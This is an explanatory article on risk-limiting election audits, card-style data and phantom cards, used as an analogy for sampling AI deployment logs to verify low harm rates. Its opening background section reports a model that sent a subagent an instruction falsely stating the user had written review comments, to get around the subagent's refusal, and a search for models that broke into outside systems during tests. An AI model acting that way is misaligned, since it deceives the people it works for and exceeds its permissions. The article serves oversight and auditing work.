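# Using election-style targeted sampling to audit AI deployment logs, and where the comparison fails

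## Background: auditing a large set of records by random sample

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of what people ask and what the systems do in response, and some publish figures on how often the systems misbehave. The logs run to millions of entries, too many for anyone to read in full, so anyone checking such a figure has to read a sample and generalize from it.

Election officials have the same difficulty with paper ballots. Since 2008, statisticians have developed the risk-limiting audit, in which people read a random sample of the ballots and either confirm the reported winner or go on to count every ballot by hand. The sample can be much smaller when officials know which ballot sheets include the contest being audited and draw only from those. AI logs also hold information about their entries, such as which product the user was using, so a log reviewer might hope to get by with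 a smaller sample in the same way.

### The claim and the log

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from monitoring the company's internal traffic. In less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses), Anthropic caught Fable 5.1 getting around a restriction to finish a user's task. Anthropic gave a similar figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. An automated pipeline produced the Fable 5.1 figure, so the figure excludes any cases the pipeline missed.

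Suppose a developer holds 10 million logged interactions and claims that fewer than 1,000 of them (0.01%, or 1 in 10,000) are harmful. The harm limit is then 1,000. A logged interaction is one recorded exchange between a user or program and an AI system, and it is the unit that a reviewer draws and reads.

A system that only answers questions may leave a record of little more than a question and an answer. Agents, which run commands and start other programs, leave longer records. The *System Card* describes a case in which a user typed only "post". A subagent (a second instance of the model, working under the first) refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another subagent with an instruction, composed in the user's name, that falsely stated that the user had written the review comments. Another safeguard blocked the command. A reader has to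 compare the user's message with the command to recognise the fault, and the model's recorded reasoning helps explain how one led to the other.

At one minute each, which is optimistic, one person would need about 83 working years to read 10 million interactions. Developers therefore use software to search large sets of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that should have been included, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing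 else as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but four known cases are too few to show how often it misses. A random sample read by people covers far fewer interactions, but it gives a bound on the number of harmful ones that does not depend on the quality of the screening software.

### Certifying a low rate

Cen and Alur, in *Auditing and its Connection to Hypothesis Testing*, treat an AI audit as a statistical test that can be used to verify developers' claims independently. To test the claim about the log, the auditor first supposes that it is false, meaning that at least 1,000 of the 10 million interactions are harmful. The auditor certifies the claim only if the sample would be very unlikely on that supposition. The risk limit sets how unlikely the sample must be. It is the largest chance the auditor will tolerate of accepting a false claim, which here is 5%.

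No regulation sets either the 5% or the 1,000, so someone has to choose and defend both numbers before drawing the sample. Levy and Perl point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's convention on AI all demand evidence that high-risk systems are safe, but none of them quantifies acceptable risk.

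The simplest rule is to certify only if the sample contains no harm at all. Let *p* be the harmful share at the harm limit, so that *p* = 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0001. One random draw misses harm with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor returns each interaction to the pool before drawing again, *n* draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor needs this to be no more than the risk limit:

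(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. With *p* = 0.0001, the exact answer is 29,956 draws. If more than 1,000 interactions were harmful, a clean sample would be even less likely, so the bound holds whenever the claim is false. The bound assumes that the reader recognises every harmful interaction in the sample.

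Drawing without replacement saves only about 45 readings. The size of the log hardly matters. For 100 million interactions and a harm limit of 10,000, the required sample is again 29,956 interactions, because the rate is still 1 in 10,000. Reading them at a minute each takes about 500 hours.

The rule is unlikely to accept a false claim, but it often rejects a true one. If the log contains 100 harmful interactions, a tenth of the limit, the chance of a clean sample is about 74%. With 500, half the limit, it is about 22%. The auditor can reduce this problem by allowing one harmful interaction in the sample, which raises the number of draws to about 47,400 and the chance of certifying the log with 100 harmful interactions to about 92%. The auditor has to choose this rule before reading any of the sample, because relaxing it after finding a harmful interaction would push the chance of accepting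 a false claim above 5%.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

*Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) defines a risk-limiting audit as any procedure that has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting the reported outcome if the reported winner did not win, and that never changes a correct outcome. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2023) explains that with a limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of catching and correcting a wrong result before officials certify it. The reasoning is the same as for the log. The auditor supposes that the reported winner lost or tied, and keeps drawing ballots until the sample is strong enough evidence against this or people have counted every paper ballot.

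These audits depend on a trustworthy paper record. Stark calls a paper record trustworthy if a full hand count of it would show the true winners, and stresses that the audit checks only the tabulation. If the paper record is wrong, an audit can show only that the machines counted it correctly. This is a practical risk because some voters use a touchscreen device that prints their ballot, and experiments have found that they rarely check the printout or notice errors in it. The ballots must also be stored securely from the moment of voting to the end of the audit, and officials have to check this separately.

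To draw ballots at random, auditors also need a list of where the paper ballots are. This list, the ballot manifest, gives the number of ballots in each batch. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, stress that the manifest must not depend on the voting machines' software, and that errors in the batch sizes about as large as the margin of victory are enough to void the audit's guarantee. The usual remedy is to count every batch by hand. In their model of large states with moderate margins, making the manifest takes 95% to 99% of the audit's total time, so an audit that samples only a few hundred ballots can still take a lot of work.

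Colorado has run statewide audits of this kind since 2017, and the Colorado Department of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs* describe the procedure. Each county prepares its manifest. At a public meeting, officials roll 20 ten-sided dice to produce a starting number, which software uses to pick ballots from the manifests. Bipartisan boards retrieve those ballots and enter the votes they see. If the entries match what the voting system recorded, the audit of that contest ends. A discrepancy that shrinks the winner's lead may lead to another round with more ballots. Discrepancies most often occur because the board pulled the wrong ballot, and the department reports no case in which the voting system switched a vote. Colorado began with a risk limit of 9% and has since lowered it to 3%.

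### Cards, contests and records

A contest is a single question put to voters, such as who should be governor. American ballots often have too many contests to fit on one sheet of paper. Each sheet is called a ballot card. The cards of one ballot generally get separated in the ballot box, and nobody can match them up again, so auditors sample individual cards rather than whole ballots.

Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2021), in *More Style, Less Work*, illustrate the records that go with the cards by means of two contests in Orange County, California. Every voter in the county can vote for governor. Only residents of one city can vote for the mayor of Irvine. If everything fits on one card, the records for four cards might look like this:

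| Position of the card | Contests on the card | Votes recorded by the voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Cart 1, tray 1, card 1 | Governor, Mayor of Irvine | Governor: candidate A; Mayor: candidate X |
| Cart 1, tray 1, card 2 | Governor | Governor: candidate B |
| Cart 1, tray 1, card 3 | Governor, Mayor of Irvine | Governor: candidate A; Mayor: no selection |
| Cart 1, tray 1, card 4 | Governor | Governor: candidate A |

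The middle column is card-style data, a list of which contests appear on which card. Each entry in the right-hand column is a cast-vote record, the voting system's own record of the votes on one card. The voter who filled out the third card left the mayoral contest blank, but the card still belongs to that contest. If the voting system left blank contests out of its records, nobody could tell that card from one that never included the contest.

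When a ballot has several cards, the two contests may be on different cards, and some cards will contain neither. Officials can get card-style data by sorting the paper by hand, which is expensive, or by inferring it from the cast-vote records. The inferred data comes from the system being audited and may be wrong, but auditors can allow for that in their calculations.

### Polling audits and comparison audits

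In a polling audit, people read the sampled cards and check whether the votes on them favour the reported winner strongly enough, without using the machines' records. In a comparison audit, they check their reading of each sampled card against the cast-vote record for that card, so the voting system must produce these records and people must be able to match each one to its card.

When a race is close, a polling audit takes much more work than a comparison audit. According to Fuller and colleagues, the sample for a polling audit grows with 1 / margin² and the sample for a comparison audit with 1 / margin, where the margin is the winner's lead as a fraction of the ballots cast. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the work of polling but only doubles the work of comparison. Polling is also harder to plan. According to McBurnett's online calculator *rlacalc*, the number of ballots a polling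 audit needs can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on which ballots are drawn, and about a quarter of the time the audit needs only 41% of the average.

The formula for the log explains the advantage of comparing single cards with their records. A wrong record can shift the margin by at most two votes, which happens when the machine credited the winner with a vote that was really for the loser. If the reported margin is 1%, at least 1 card in 200 must therefore differ from its record for the outcome to be wrong. With *p* = 1/200, the formula gives 598 draws, so if 598 random cards all match their records, the auditor can confirm the winner at a 5% risk limit. A working audit draws more than this to allow for a few innocent mistakes. For a 1% margin in Connecticut, Fuller and colleagues cite around 1,200 ballots. Checking whole batches against their machine subtotals, which is the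 fallback when nobody can match single cards to records, would take more than 500,000.

Most comparison audits also consider how each record differs from its card, because an error in the loser's favour doesn't cast doubt on the win. In *Doing More With Less*, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025) check only whether the two differ. Their method needs a larger sample, but only slightly larger when mismatches are rare and the auditor has a good lower bound on the margin.

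That yes-or-no version is the election audit most similar to the log audit. As in a polling audit, the log reviewer reads each interaction without relying on the developer's opinion of it. But a developer who reports almost no harm has in effect recorded nearly every interaction as "harmless", so each harmful one the reviewer finds is a mismatch. This is why the log sample grows with 1 / *p*, as in a comparison audit. The log sample is still fifty times the size of the 598-card sample, because the log auditor has to rule out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, while the election auditor had to rule out a rate of 1 in 200.

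## How card-style data shrink an election audit

### Dilution

The 598-card sample for a 1% margin assumes that every card the auditors might draw lists the contest, which is rarely true of local contests. Suppose a county has 100,000 cards and a mayoral race appears on 10,000 of them. The reported winner leads by 100 votes, which is 1% of the cards that list the race. One wrong record can change the margin by at most two votes, so at least 50 records must be wrong if the reported winner really lost or tied.

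If the auditors draw only from the 10,000 mayoral cards, those 50 wrong records are 1 in 200 and the sample is again 598 cards. If they draw from all 100,000 cards, the same 50 records are 1 in 2,000 and the formula gives 5,990 cards, nine in ten of which don't list the race.

Glazer and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if a contest is on a fraction *f* of the cards, a sample from all the cards has to be roughly 1/*f* times as large as a sample from only the cards that list the contest. In 2018, only 687 of the 399,591 registered voters in San Mateo County, California, could vote on one local measure, which makes 1/*f* about 580.

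Card-style data also shrink audits of large contests when a ballot has several cards. If each ballot has four cards, the race for governor appears on only a quarter of all cards, so drawing only from that quarter cuts the expected number of draws by 75%.

The quantity behind all this is the diluted margin, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by the size of the pool of cards that the auditors draw from. Glazer and colleagues distinguish two versions of it:

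- The *partially diluted margin* divides the lead by the number of cards that list the contest, including cards on which the voter left it blank.
- The *fully diluted margin* divides the lead by the number of cards in the population from which the auditors actually draw.

In the mayoral race, the partially diluted margin is 1%. The fully diluted margin is 0.1% if the auditors draw from the whole county and 1% if they draw only from mayoral cards. News reports usually give the lead as a share of valid votes, which is generally a little higher because it leaves out the blanks.

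For a comparison audit, the sample size is a constant divided by the fully diluted margin:

sample size = *ρ* / diluted margin.

At a 5% risk limit, ruling out a share *p* of wrong records takes about 3/*p* draws. The auditors have to rule out a share equal to half the diluted margin, so *ρ* is about 6. A stricter risk limit or an allowance for innocent mistakes raises *ρ*.

### Two contests in one county

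The main example in the 2021 paper by Glazer and colleagues has 10,000 ballots of one card each. A countywide contest is on every card, and its winner leads by 5,500 votes to 4,500. A smaller contest is on 1,000 of the cards, and its winner leads by 550 to 450. Both contests therefore have a partially diluted margin of 10%. The calculation uses a risk limit of 5% and assumes that 1 record in 1,000 overstates the winner's lead by one vote, as happens when a machine misses a vote for the loser.

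Auditing the countywide contest takes 64 cards. Without card-style data, the smaller contest's 100-vote lead is divided by all 10,000 cards, which gives a fully diluted margin of 1%. At that margin, the auditors need 721 cards. Those cards also cover the countywide contest, so the total is 721.

With card-style data, the auditors first draw 64 cards from the whole county. About six of these will list the smaller contest, so the auditors draw 58 more from the cards that list it. This gives them 64 cards for the smaller contest and about 122 in total, which is roughly a sixth of the work of an audit without card-style data.

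If each ballot has several cards, the gap widens:

| Cards per ballot | Total cards | Fully diluted margin of the smaller contest, without card-style data | Cards to draw without card-style data | Cards to draw with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 721 | about 122 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 1,712 | 122 to 128 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 9,775 | 122 to 128 |

The targeted sample stays the same size however many cards a ballot has, because the extra cards are never drawn. It is 122 cards if every card with the smaller contest also lists the countywide one. If the two contests are on different cards, no card can count toward both samples, and the total is 64 + 64 = 128.

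The untargeted sample sizes grow faster than the 1/*f* rule predicts. Going from one card per ballot to five should multiply the sample by five, to about 3,600, but the paper gives 9,775 because *ρ* isn't constant. The assumed errors reduce the winner's lead by one vote per 1,000 cards, which is a tenth of the lead at a diluted margin of 1% but half of it at 0.2%. Auditors need many more cards to confirm the remaining half, so *ρ* roughly triples, from about 6.3 for the countywide contest on one-card ballots to nearly 20.

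This assumption inflates the sample size for the untargeted audit. A record can't overstate the lead in a contest that neither it nor its card lists, so errors should become rarer as irrelevant cards enter the population. If only cards with the smaller contest had errors, at the same rate of 1 in 1,000, the paper's formula would give an untargeted sample of about 3,160 cards for the five-card ballot. The targeted sample would still be about 25 times smaller, so most of the saving doesn't depend on the assumption about errors.

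### One sample for many contests

About six of the 122 cards count towards both contests. Reusing cards is safe when every card with the smaller contest also lists the larger one. If some cards list the smaller contest without the larger one, reuse can bias the audit. A sample drawn for the larger contest never includes those cards, so it is not a random sample of cards with the smaller contest.

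Consistent sampling solves this problem. The procedure in the paper goes as follows:

1. Software gives every card that lists an audited contest a random number between 0 and 1, whatever else is on the card.
2. The auditors decide how many cards each contest needs. They set a threshold for each contest so that exactly that many of the cards listing it have numbers at or below the threshold.
3. Officials retrieve each card whose number is at or below the threshold of at least one contest on it.
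4. The card counts towards every contest on it whose threshold is at least as high as the card's number.

The paper illustrates this with twelve cards. Five list only contest B, three list only contest S, and four list both, so B is on nine cards and S is on seven. The audit needs five cards for B and two for S. The auditors line up all twelve in order of their random numbers and take the first five that list B and the first two that list S. Here the second S card comes before the fifth B card, so any S card that also lists B is already among the five. Officials pull five cards if both S cards also list B, and seven if neither does.

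The first two S cards in the line are a fair random sample of all seven, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the contests. A third S card, which also lists B, might turn up among the five cards sampled for B. It doesn't count towards S, because its number is above the threshold for S. Counting it would favour cards that list both contests over cards that list only S.

If a contest is still unconfirmed after the first round, the auditors raise its threshold and continue through the cards in order. The cards they have already read stay in the sample. Contests that have met their risk limits drop out.

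Each contest has a sampling fraction, the number of cards it needs divided by the number that list it. A card's chance of selection is the largest fraction among its contests, and the sum of these chances over all cards is the expected number of cards to audit. In Orange County's 2020 election, a statewide measure called Proposition 17 needed 1,488 of the 1,546,210 cards that listed it, or about 0.1%. The Irvine city council race needed 3,930 of 129,948, or about 3%. A card listing both would have a 3% chance of selection, so auditing Proposition 17 would add no work for that card.

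### The Orange County estimates

Glazer and colleagues (2023) wrote open-source software for this method and applied it to records of two general elections in Orange County, which has more registered voters than 24 US states. They asked how many cards an audit of every contest would need at a 5% risk limit.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | 181 | 214 |
| Cards cast | 3,094,308 | 1,989,416 |
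| Estimated sample if the records have no errors | 20,112 (0.6%) | 62,251 (3.1%) |
| Estimated sample with one error per 1,000 records | 37,996 (1.2%) | 119,814 (6.0%) |
| Estimated sample with no errors, leaving out contests with margins of 0.5% or less | 9,228 (0.3%) | 11,053 (0.6%) |

Without card-style data, the 2020 audit would have required people to read every card, and the 2022 audit every card but one. In 2020, each of 27 contests would have required reading more than 99% of the county's cards even if it had been the only one audited.

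One contest, a school board race, was tied at 1,805 votes for each candidate. No sample can confirm a tie, so the auditors must count all 4,164 cards in that race. Card-style data let them pull only those cards instead of searching through more than three million to find them.

Even with card-style data, close contests account for most of the cards auditors have to check. The 2022 sample is three times the size of the 2020 sample, even though voters cast a third fewer cards, largely because more races were extremely close. A school board race in Fountain Valley with a diluted margin of about 0.03% required a sample of 21,772 of its 23,512 cards. Leaving out the three contests with margins below 0.1% would reduce the 2022 sample from 62,251 cards to 22,110. Many states automatically recount such races, and a full manual recount makes an audit unnecessary.

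Close contests are also why one error per 1,000 records nearly doubles both totals. When contests with margins of 0.5% or less are excluded, the same error rate raises the totals by only about a quarter.

All these figures are estimates from historical data, made without pulling any cards. The calculation treats statewide contests as if they took place entirely within Orange County, and it assumes that auditors can match every card to its record. To make that match for cards cast at vote centres, the county might first have to rescan the paper.

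California requires counties to hand-count about 1% of precincts, which in Orange County came to 53,163 cards in 2020 and 51,346 in 2022. The targeted audit would have been smaller in 2020 and larger in 2022. Counting a whole precinct is easier than finding the same number of scattered cards, although hand-counting teams generally have four people and comparison teams only two. The 1% count also doesn't establish that any of the reported winners actually won, whereas the targeted audit would limit the risk for every contest.

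### Where the saving is small

Card-style data don't shrink the sample if the contest is on every card, as a governor's race is in a county with one-card ballots. They also don't help if a countywide contest is close enough to require a large sample anyway. In the 10,000-ballot example, lowering the countywide margin from 10% to 0.5% raises that contest's sample from 64 cards to 1,712. About 171 of those cards would list the smaller contest by chance, which is more than the 64 it needs.

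In most places the savings are somewhere in between. Glazer and colleagues analyzed two real elections from 2018, each in a county that used two-card ballots. They paired a US Senate contest with a local or district one and treated the Senate contest as if it were confined to the county.

In Inyo County, a race for county supervisor was on 1,435 of 5,919 ballots and had a margin of 36 votes. In the Senate primary, where the top two candidates advance, second place led third by 122 votes. A comparison audit of both contests would require reading 3,734 cards without card-style data and 588 with it. In Orange County, where a congressional race was on 28% of 1,106,729 ballots, the audit would require 1,452 cards without the data and 225 with it. Card-style data reduce the number of cards by about 85% in both counties, but Inyo would still have to read 588 of its 11,838 cards, about 5%, while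 Orange County would read about 1 in 10,000.

Polling audits benefit less because a county that can't link records to single cards usually can't tell which contests are on which card without sorting the paper by hand. It may still know which containers hold ballots from a given district. If all the cards of a ballot stay in the same container, auditors can skip the containers from other districts, but irrelevant cards in the remaining containers still dilute the sample.

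With two-card ballots, a small contest on 30% of ballots and 10% margins in both contests, a polling audit would take about 4,053 cards from the full population. Knowing which containers hold which contests would reduce this to 2,067 if the contests share a card and to 2,432 if they don't. In the Inyo example, the same knowledge reduces a full hand count of 11,838 cards to 8,462, a saving of 29%. The paper notes that counting every card is then probably less work than retrieving most of them in random order. The reduction is larger in Orange County, from 25,989 cards to 8,702, but this is still almost 40 times the targeted comparison sample.

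A comparison audit can run into the same difficulty for some of its cards. In San Francisco, officials can't match the records of in-person votes to individual cards, according to the documentation for rlauxe (2025), an independently written software library for risk-limiting audits. They know only which pile of cards goes with which group of records. Auditors must then treat every card in a pile as if it listed every contest in the pile, which lowers the diluted margin. In the 2024 general election, this affected 216,286 of 1,603,908 records, according to rlauxe's *Case Studies* (2025). The other 86% came from votes by mail, for which auditors can use the card-style data in full.

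### Use in binding audits

San Francisco used card-style data in a pilot audit in November 2019. Since then, no state or county appears to have adopted targeted sampling for binding audits, though the audits themselves have spread. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026 and that, by the state's count, 16 states already use the process.

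Several states check whole batches, so they don't need a list of what is on each card when they draw the sample. Rhode Island's 2022 audit of the governor's race covered 15 batches with more than 10,600 ballots (Coles and Lindeman, *Rhode Island Risk-Limiting Audit 2022 General Election Report*, 2026). In November 2026, Georgia audited 20 contests by counting more than a million ballots by hand (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026).

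Colorado is a better candidate because it draws single cards and has a record for each one. In *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018) told the state that it would eventually need to restrict the sample to ballots reported to contain the contest in order to audit smaller contests, though this wasn't essential in the short run. They added that the method requires an independent count of the ballots that contain the contest, since the voting system's own list may be wrong.

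Colorado doesn't seem to have acted on this advice. The Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) doesn't limit the draw to cards that list the contest. In November 2025 the developer of rlauxe wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, the state had not made the recommended changes.

In a Republican primary for governor, the Colorado Secretary of State divided a lead of 40,180 votes by all 1,073,075 cards from both parties' primaries, although the two leading Republicans had only about 569,000 votes between them. The resulting diluted margin of 3.74% required a sample of 195 cards.

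Boulder County's *2025 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2025) describes the audit of a City of Boulder measure that passed by 21,082 votes to 11,435. The county examined 93 of 121,584 cards, at a 3% risk limit. Dividing the lead by the total number of cards in the county gives a diluted margin of 7.9%, which requires a sample of about 92. If the county had drawn only from cards listing the measure, about 25 might have been enough, or slightly more depending on how many voters left it blank.

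The 2024 presidential contest was on 3,239,722 of Colorado's 4,746,866 cards. The state needed 99 cards to audit it, and targeting would have reduced this to about 68, which is hardly a reason to rewrite the state's software. Targeting is worthwhile when officials want to audit every contest, but few laws require that. Glazer and colleagues noted in 2023 that Georgia required an audit of one contest every two years and Colorado required audits of two contests per election.

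Software already exists for much of the job. Glazer and colleagues' program reads the records of two major voting systems. VotingWorks' *Arlo*, a widely available audit tool, uses consistent sampling to make the samples for different contests overlap. Pennsylvania used Arlo for its 2024 audit, but audited only one statewide race, by batches, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*.

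Officials who sample from all cards can also reduce the work by choosing contests that are easier to audit. Colorado's rule requires the Secretary of State to consider whether county clerks can finish in time when selecting the contests to audit. Audit boards record the votes in every contest on the cards they pull, but only the selected contests determine the number of cards. A close local race that would require thousands of cards can therefore go without a risk limit.

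## How an election audit stays valid when its card-style data are wrong

Card-style data usually come from the cast-vote records, which the voting system under audit produces. If the system is faulty, its list of the cards that contain a contest may also be wrong, and auditors who sample only from that list will never see the cards it omits.

*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes one such fault in Humboldt County, California. After the November 2008 election, a project that rescanned the county's paper ballots with separate equipment found that a defect in the county's election software had silently discarded the results of an entire batch. A sample drawn from the software's own results could not have included a ballot from that batch.

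Auditors can still use the system's list if they know, from another source, the largest number of cards that could contain the contest (the independent count). They can use this count to work out how many cards the list might be missing, though not which ones. They then assume the worst about that many cards.

### Where the independent count comes from

A contest appears only once on each ballot, so the number of cards containing the Irvine mayor's race can't exceed the number of people who voted in Irvine. Officials can get such a limit from signatures in pollbooks (the lists of voters at polling places), records of ballots mailed out and returned, or the number of registered voters.

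The count of cards has to come from outside the voting system, because software that lost a batch of ballots would probably leave it out of its own total. The software that Glazer and colleagues released in 2023 requires the user to enter a limit on the number of cards based on records of who voted, and they warn against using the voting system's own number. They add that without this information even a full hand count is meaningless, since nobody could tell whether it included every valid card.

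Auditors can sometimes check an untrusted exact figure against a rough independent one. Fuller and colleagues propose this for the manifest, which is laborious to make by hand. Officials weigh or measure each batch of ballots to estimate its size, for example to within 10%, and compare the estimates with the sizes the machines report. They then count a random sample of batches by hand, with larger batches more likely to be chosen. If every sampled batch passes, probably few ballots are in batches with badly wrong sizes, and the auditors include the remaining uncertainty in the risk limit. In the paper's model of a California contest with a 3% margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster. The test covers only batch sizes, so auditors who target a contest still need an independent count of the cards that contain it.

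### The procedure

The 2021 paper by Glazer and colleagues sets out the steps:

1. The auditors compare the number of records that list the contest with the independent count. If there are more records than the count allows, they stop, because they can't confirm the result.
2. If there are fewer records, the auditors add phantoms until the two numbers match. A phantom is a placeholder for a card that may exist but that the records don't list. Each phantom belongs to one contest only, so a phantom for the mayoral race has no effect on the race for governor.
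3. Every phantom gets a random number, just as a real card does, and has the same chance of selection as the real cards in its contest.
4. If the auditors draw a phantom, or a card that they can't find, they score it in the way least favourable to the reported winner.

Excess records in step 1 may mean that someone has stuffed the ballot box. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, Bañuelos and Stark (2012) advise officials to count the containers again and look for evidence of fraud, but offer no statistical remedy.

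In step 4, the auditors act as if they had found a card with a vote for the loser. The effect on the winner's lead depends on what the record shows. Stark's 2020 paper gives the scoring, which also covers a card that turns out not to contain the contest:

| What the auditors draw | What the record shows | Votes taken off the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A phantom | Nothing, so it counts as no vote | 1 |
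| A card that is missing or lacks the contest | A vote for the winner | 2 |
| A card that is missing or lacks the contest | No selection | 1 |
| A card that is missing or lacks the contest | A vote for the loser | 0 |

Bañuelos and Stark's original rule subtracted two votes for every phantom. Subtracting one is enough here because a phantom's record added nothing to the reported lead, so the largest possible error is one missing vote for the loser.

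Auditors can use the same method when officials withhold records, as Colorado does when publishing a record might reveal how someone voted. They can leave those votes out of the tally and add phantoms in their place. If they keep the votes in the tally, they must assume that any withheld record they draw showed a vote for the winner.

### Why auditors penalise only the phantoms they draw

Bañuelos and Stark prove that auditors can allow for missing cards by penalising only the phantoms they draw, without subtracting every missing card from the winner's lead before the audit starts. Their proof concerns errors in the ballot manifest, and Stark later extended the method to card-style data.

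Suppose the manifest lists 142 ballots in a container that really holds 140. The manifest's total is correct, so some other container must hold two more ballots than listed. The auditors can never draw those two extra ballots, because the manifest has no entries for them. But they can draw places 141 and 142 in the first container and find nothing there.

Moving the two extra ballots into the two empty places would give every ballot the same chance of selection, as the audit requires. Nobody knows what those two ballots show, but the auditors already give each empty place the worst possible score for the winner. The evidence for the winner therefore can't look stronger than it would with a correct manifest, so the risk limit still holds.

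If the manifest lists too few ballots, the auditors add an imaginary container with a "phantom" ballot for each one that might be missing. When they know only an upper limit on the number of ballots, some phantoms may stand for ballots that never existed. Scoring those phantoms against the winner makes the audit longer but doesn't increase the risk of confirming a wrong outcome. Phantoms that the auditors don't draw need no separate penalty because the drawn ones represent them, just as the sampled cards represent the cards still in the boxes.

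All of this depends on having an upper limit on the number of ballots. Stark points out that without one, any number of ballots could be missing and any candidate could be the true winner. Bañuelos and Stark say their method doesn't help if the limit is missing or too weak, and they doubt any method could. Nobody keeps a comparable count of harmful AI interactions.

### A worked example

Suppose an independent count puts a contest on 1,000 cards, but the system's records list it on 980. The records show 540 votes for the winner and 440 for the loser, a lead of 100. The auditors add 20 phantom cards to bring the pool to 1,000, so the diluted margin is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

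At worst, all 20 missing cards are votes for the loser and the true lead is 80. The phantoms that stand in for these cards make up 2% of the pool, so about 2% of draws will land on a phantom. Each one has no card to fetch and takes a vote off the lead. With no phantoms and no errors, the formula that Glazer and colleagues use gives a sample of 63 cards at a 5% risk limit. With the 20 phantoms, it gives about 86 draws, of which one or two will probably be phantoms. If the auditors had instead reduced the lead to 80 votes at the start, the formula would have given 78 draws. The phantoms increase the sample about as much as cutting the lead by 20 votes would, or slightly more.

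Now suppose the system has left out 150 cards. Its records list the contest on 850, with 475 votes for the winner and 375 for the loser, so the lead is still 100. If all 150 missing cards were votes for the loser, the loser would have 525 votes and would have won. The auditors can see this before they draw any cards, so they know sampling can't confirm the result. The reported winner may well have won, since the lead would grow to about 118 if the missing cards split like the others, but the auditors have no evidence that they do. When the discrepancy in card counts is large enough to change the outcome, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation and a full manual check of the manifest, and possibly a hand count of the votes.

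An independent count that is too high has the same effect as missing cards. If 1,500 people are registered to vote in this contest and the auditors have no better limit, they must add at least 500 phantoms, and the audit can't confirm a lead of 100 votes. Bañuelos and Stark therefore describe registration as a weak limit, and pollbook signatures and ballot accounting (checking the ballots printed against those used and unused) as tighter ones.

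Orange County's 2020 election gives an idea of the gaps that might arise in practice. Voters cast 1,546,570 ballots, and 1,546,210 cards listed the statewide measure Proposition 17. If the county used the number of ballots as its limit, the measure would get 360 phantoms. The lead was roughly 6,000 votes, so the audit would need only a slightly larger sample. Fountain Valley's 2022 school board race had a lead of only about seven votes, so an independent count ten cards too high would prevent auditors from confirming the winner by sampling.

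### Cards wrongly listed and cards wrongly left out

The system's list may mistakenly include a card that doesn't contain the contest, or leave out one that does.

A wrongly listed card is in the pool, so the auditors may draw it and see the mistake. They then score it as a vote for the loser, which may force them to draw more cards. If the system lists many such cards without leaving any out, the number of records may exceed the independent count, and the auditors have to stop and find out why. Either way, the mistake makes more work for them but doesn't make them more likely to confirm the wrong winner.

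A card that the system wrongly leaves out is more dangerous because the auditors can never draw it. If nobody noticed the omissions, the missing cards could hold enough votes for the reported loser to reverse the result, and every card in the sample would still match its record.

The independent count prevents this, because each omitted card must have either a phantom or a wrongly listed card in its place. In the contest with an independent count of 1,000 and 980 records, suppose 5 of the 980 listed cards don't contain the contest. The system has then correctly listed 975 cards, so it can have omitted at most 25. The pool contains 25 replacements, made up of 20 phantoms and the 5 wrongly listed cards. The auditors can draw any of these, and they score each one at least as harshly as they would have scored the omitted card.

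This is also why auditors have to count a drawn card that lacks the contest as a vote for the loser, not as a blank. Suppose that 1,000 cards really contain the contest and the reported winner lost, by 480 votes to 520. A corrupt system leaves out 80 cards with votes for the loser and replaces them with 80 cards from another city, whose records show votes for the reported winner. The records then give the reported winner a lead of 560 to 440. They still list exactly 1,000 cards, so their total matches the independent count and the auditors add no phantoms.

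About 8% of draws will pick a card from the other city. The auditors score each one as a vote for the loser, which takes two votes off the lead. Across the whole pool this comes to 160 votes, more than the reported lead of 120, so the risk limit protects against confirming the wrong winner. If the auditors scored these cards as blanks, each would take off only one vote. The reported winner would then appear to lead by 40, and with enough draws the auditors would probably confirm a candidate who lost.

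### Drawing from every card instead

Auditors can also catch omitted cards directly if they draw from all the cards in the election. SOBA, which Benaloh and colleagues designed in 2011 to let the public check an audit without exposing how individuals voted, draws from all the cards. Officials publish a ballot style file, which lists every ballot and the contests it should contain. Anyone can then check that no ballot appears twice and that the number of ballots listed for each contest matches the reported total.

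When the auditors draw a ballot, they compare the contests on it with its entry in the file. If the entry lists a contest that isn't on the ballot, they act as if the ballot showed a vote for the runner-up. If the ballot contains a contest that the entry omits, they act as if the system had recorded a vote for the winner. Both kinds of error therefore count against the result, and an omission is as likely to appear in the sample as any other error.

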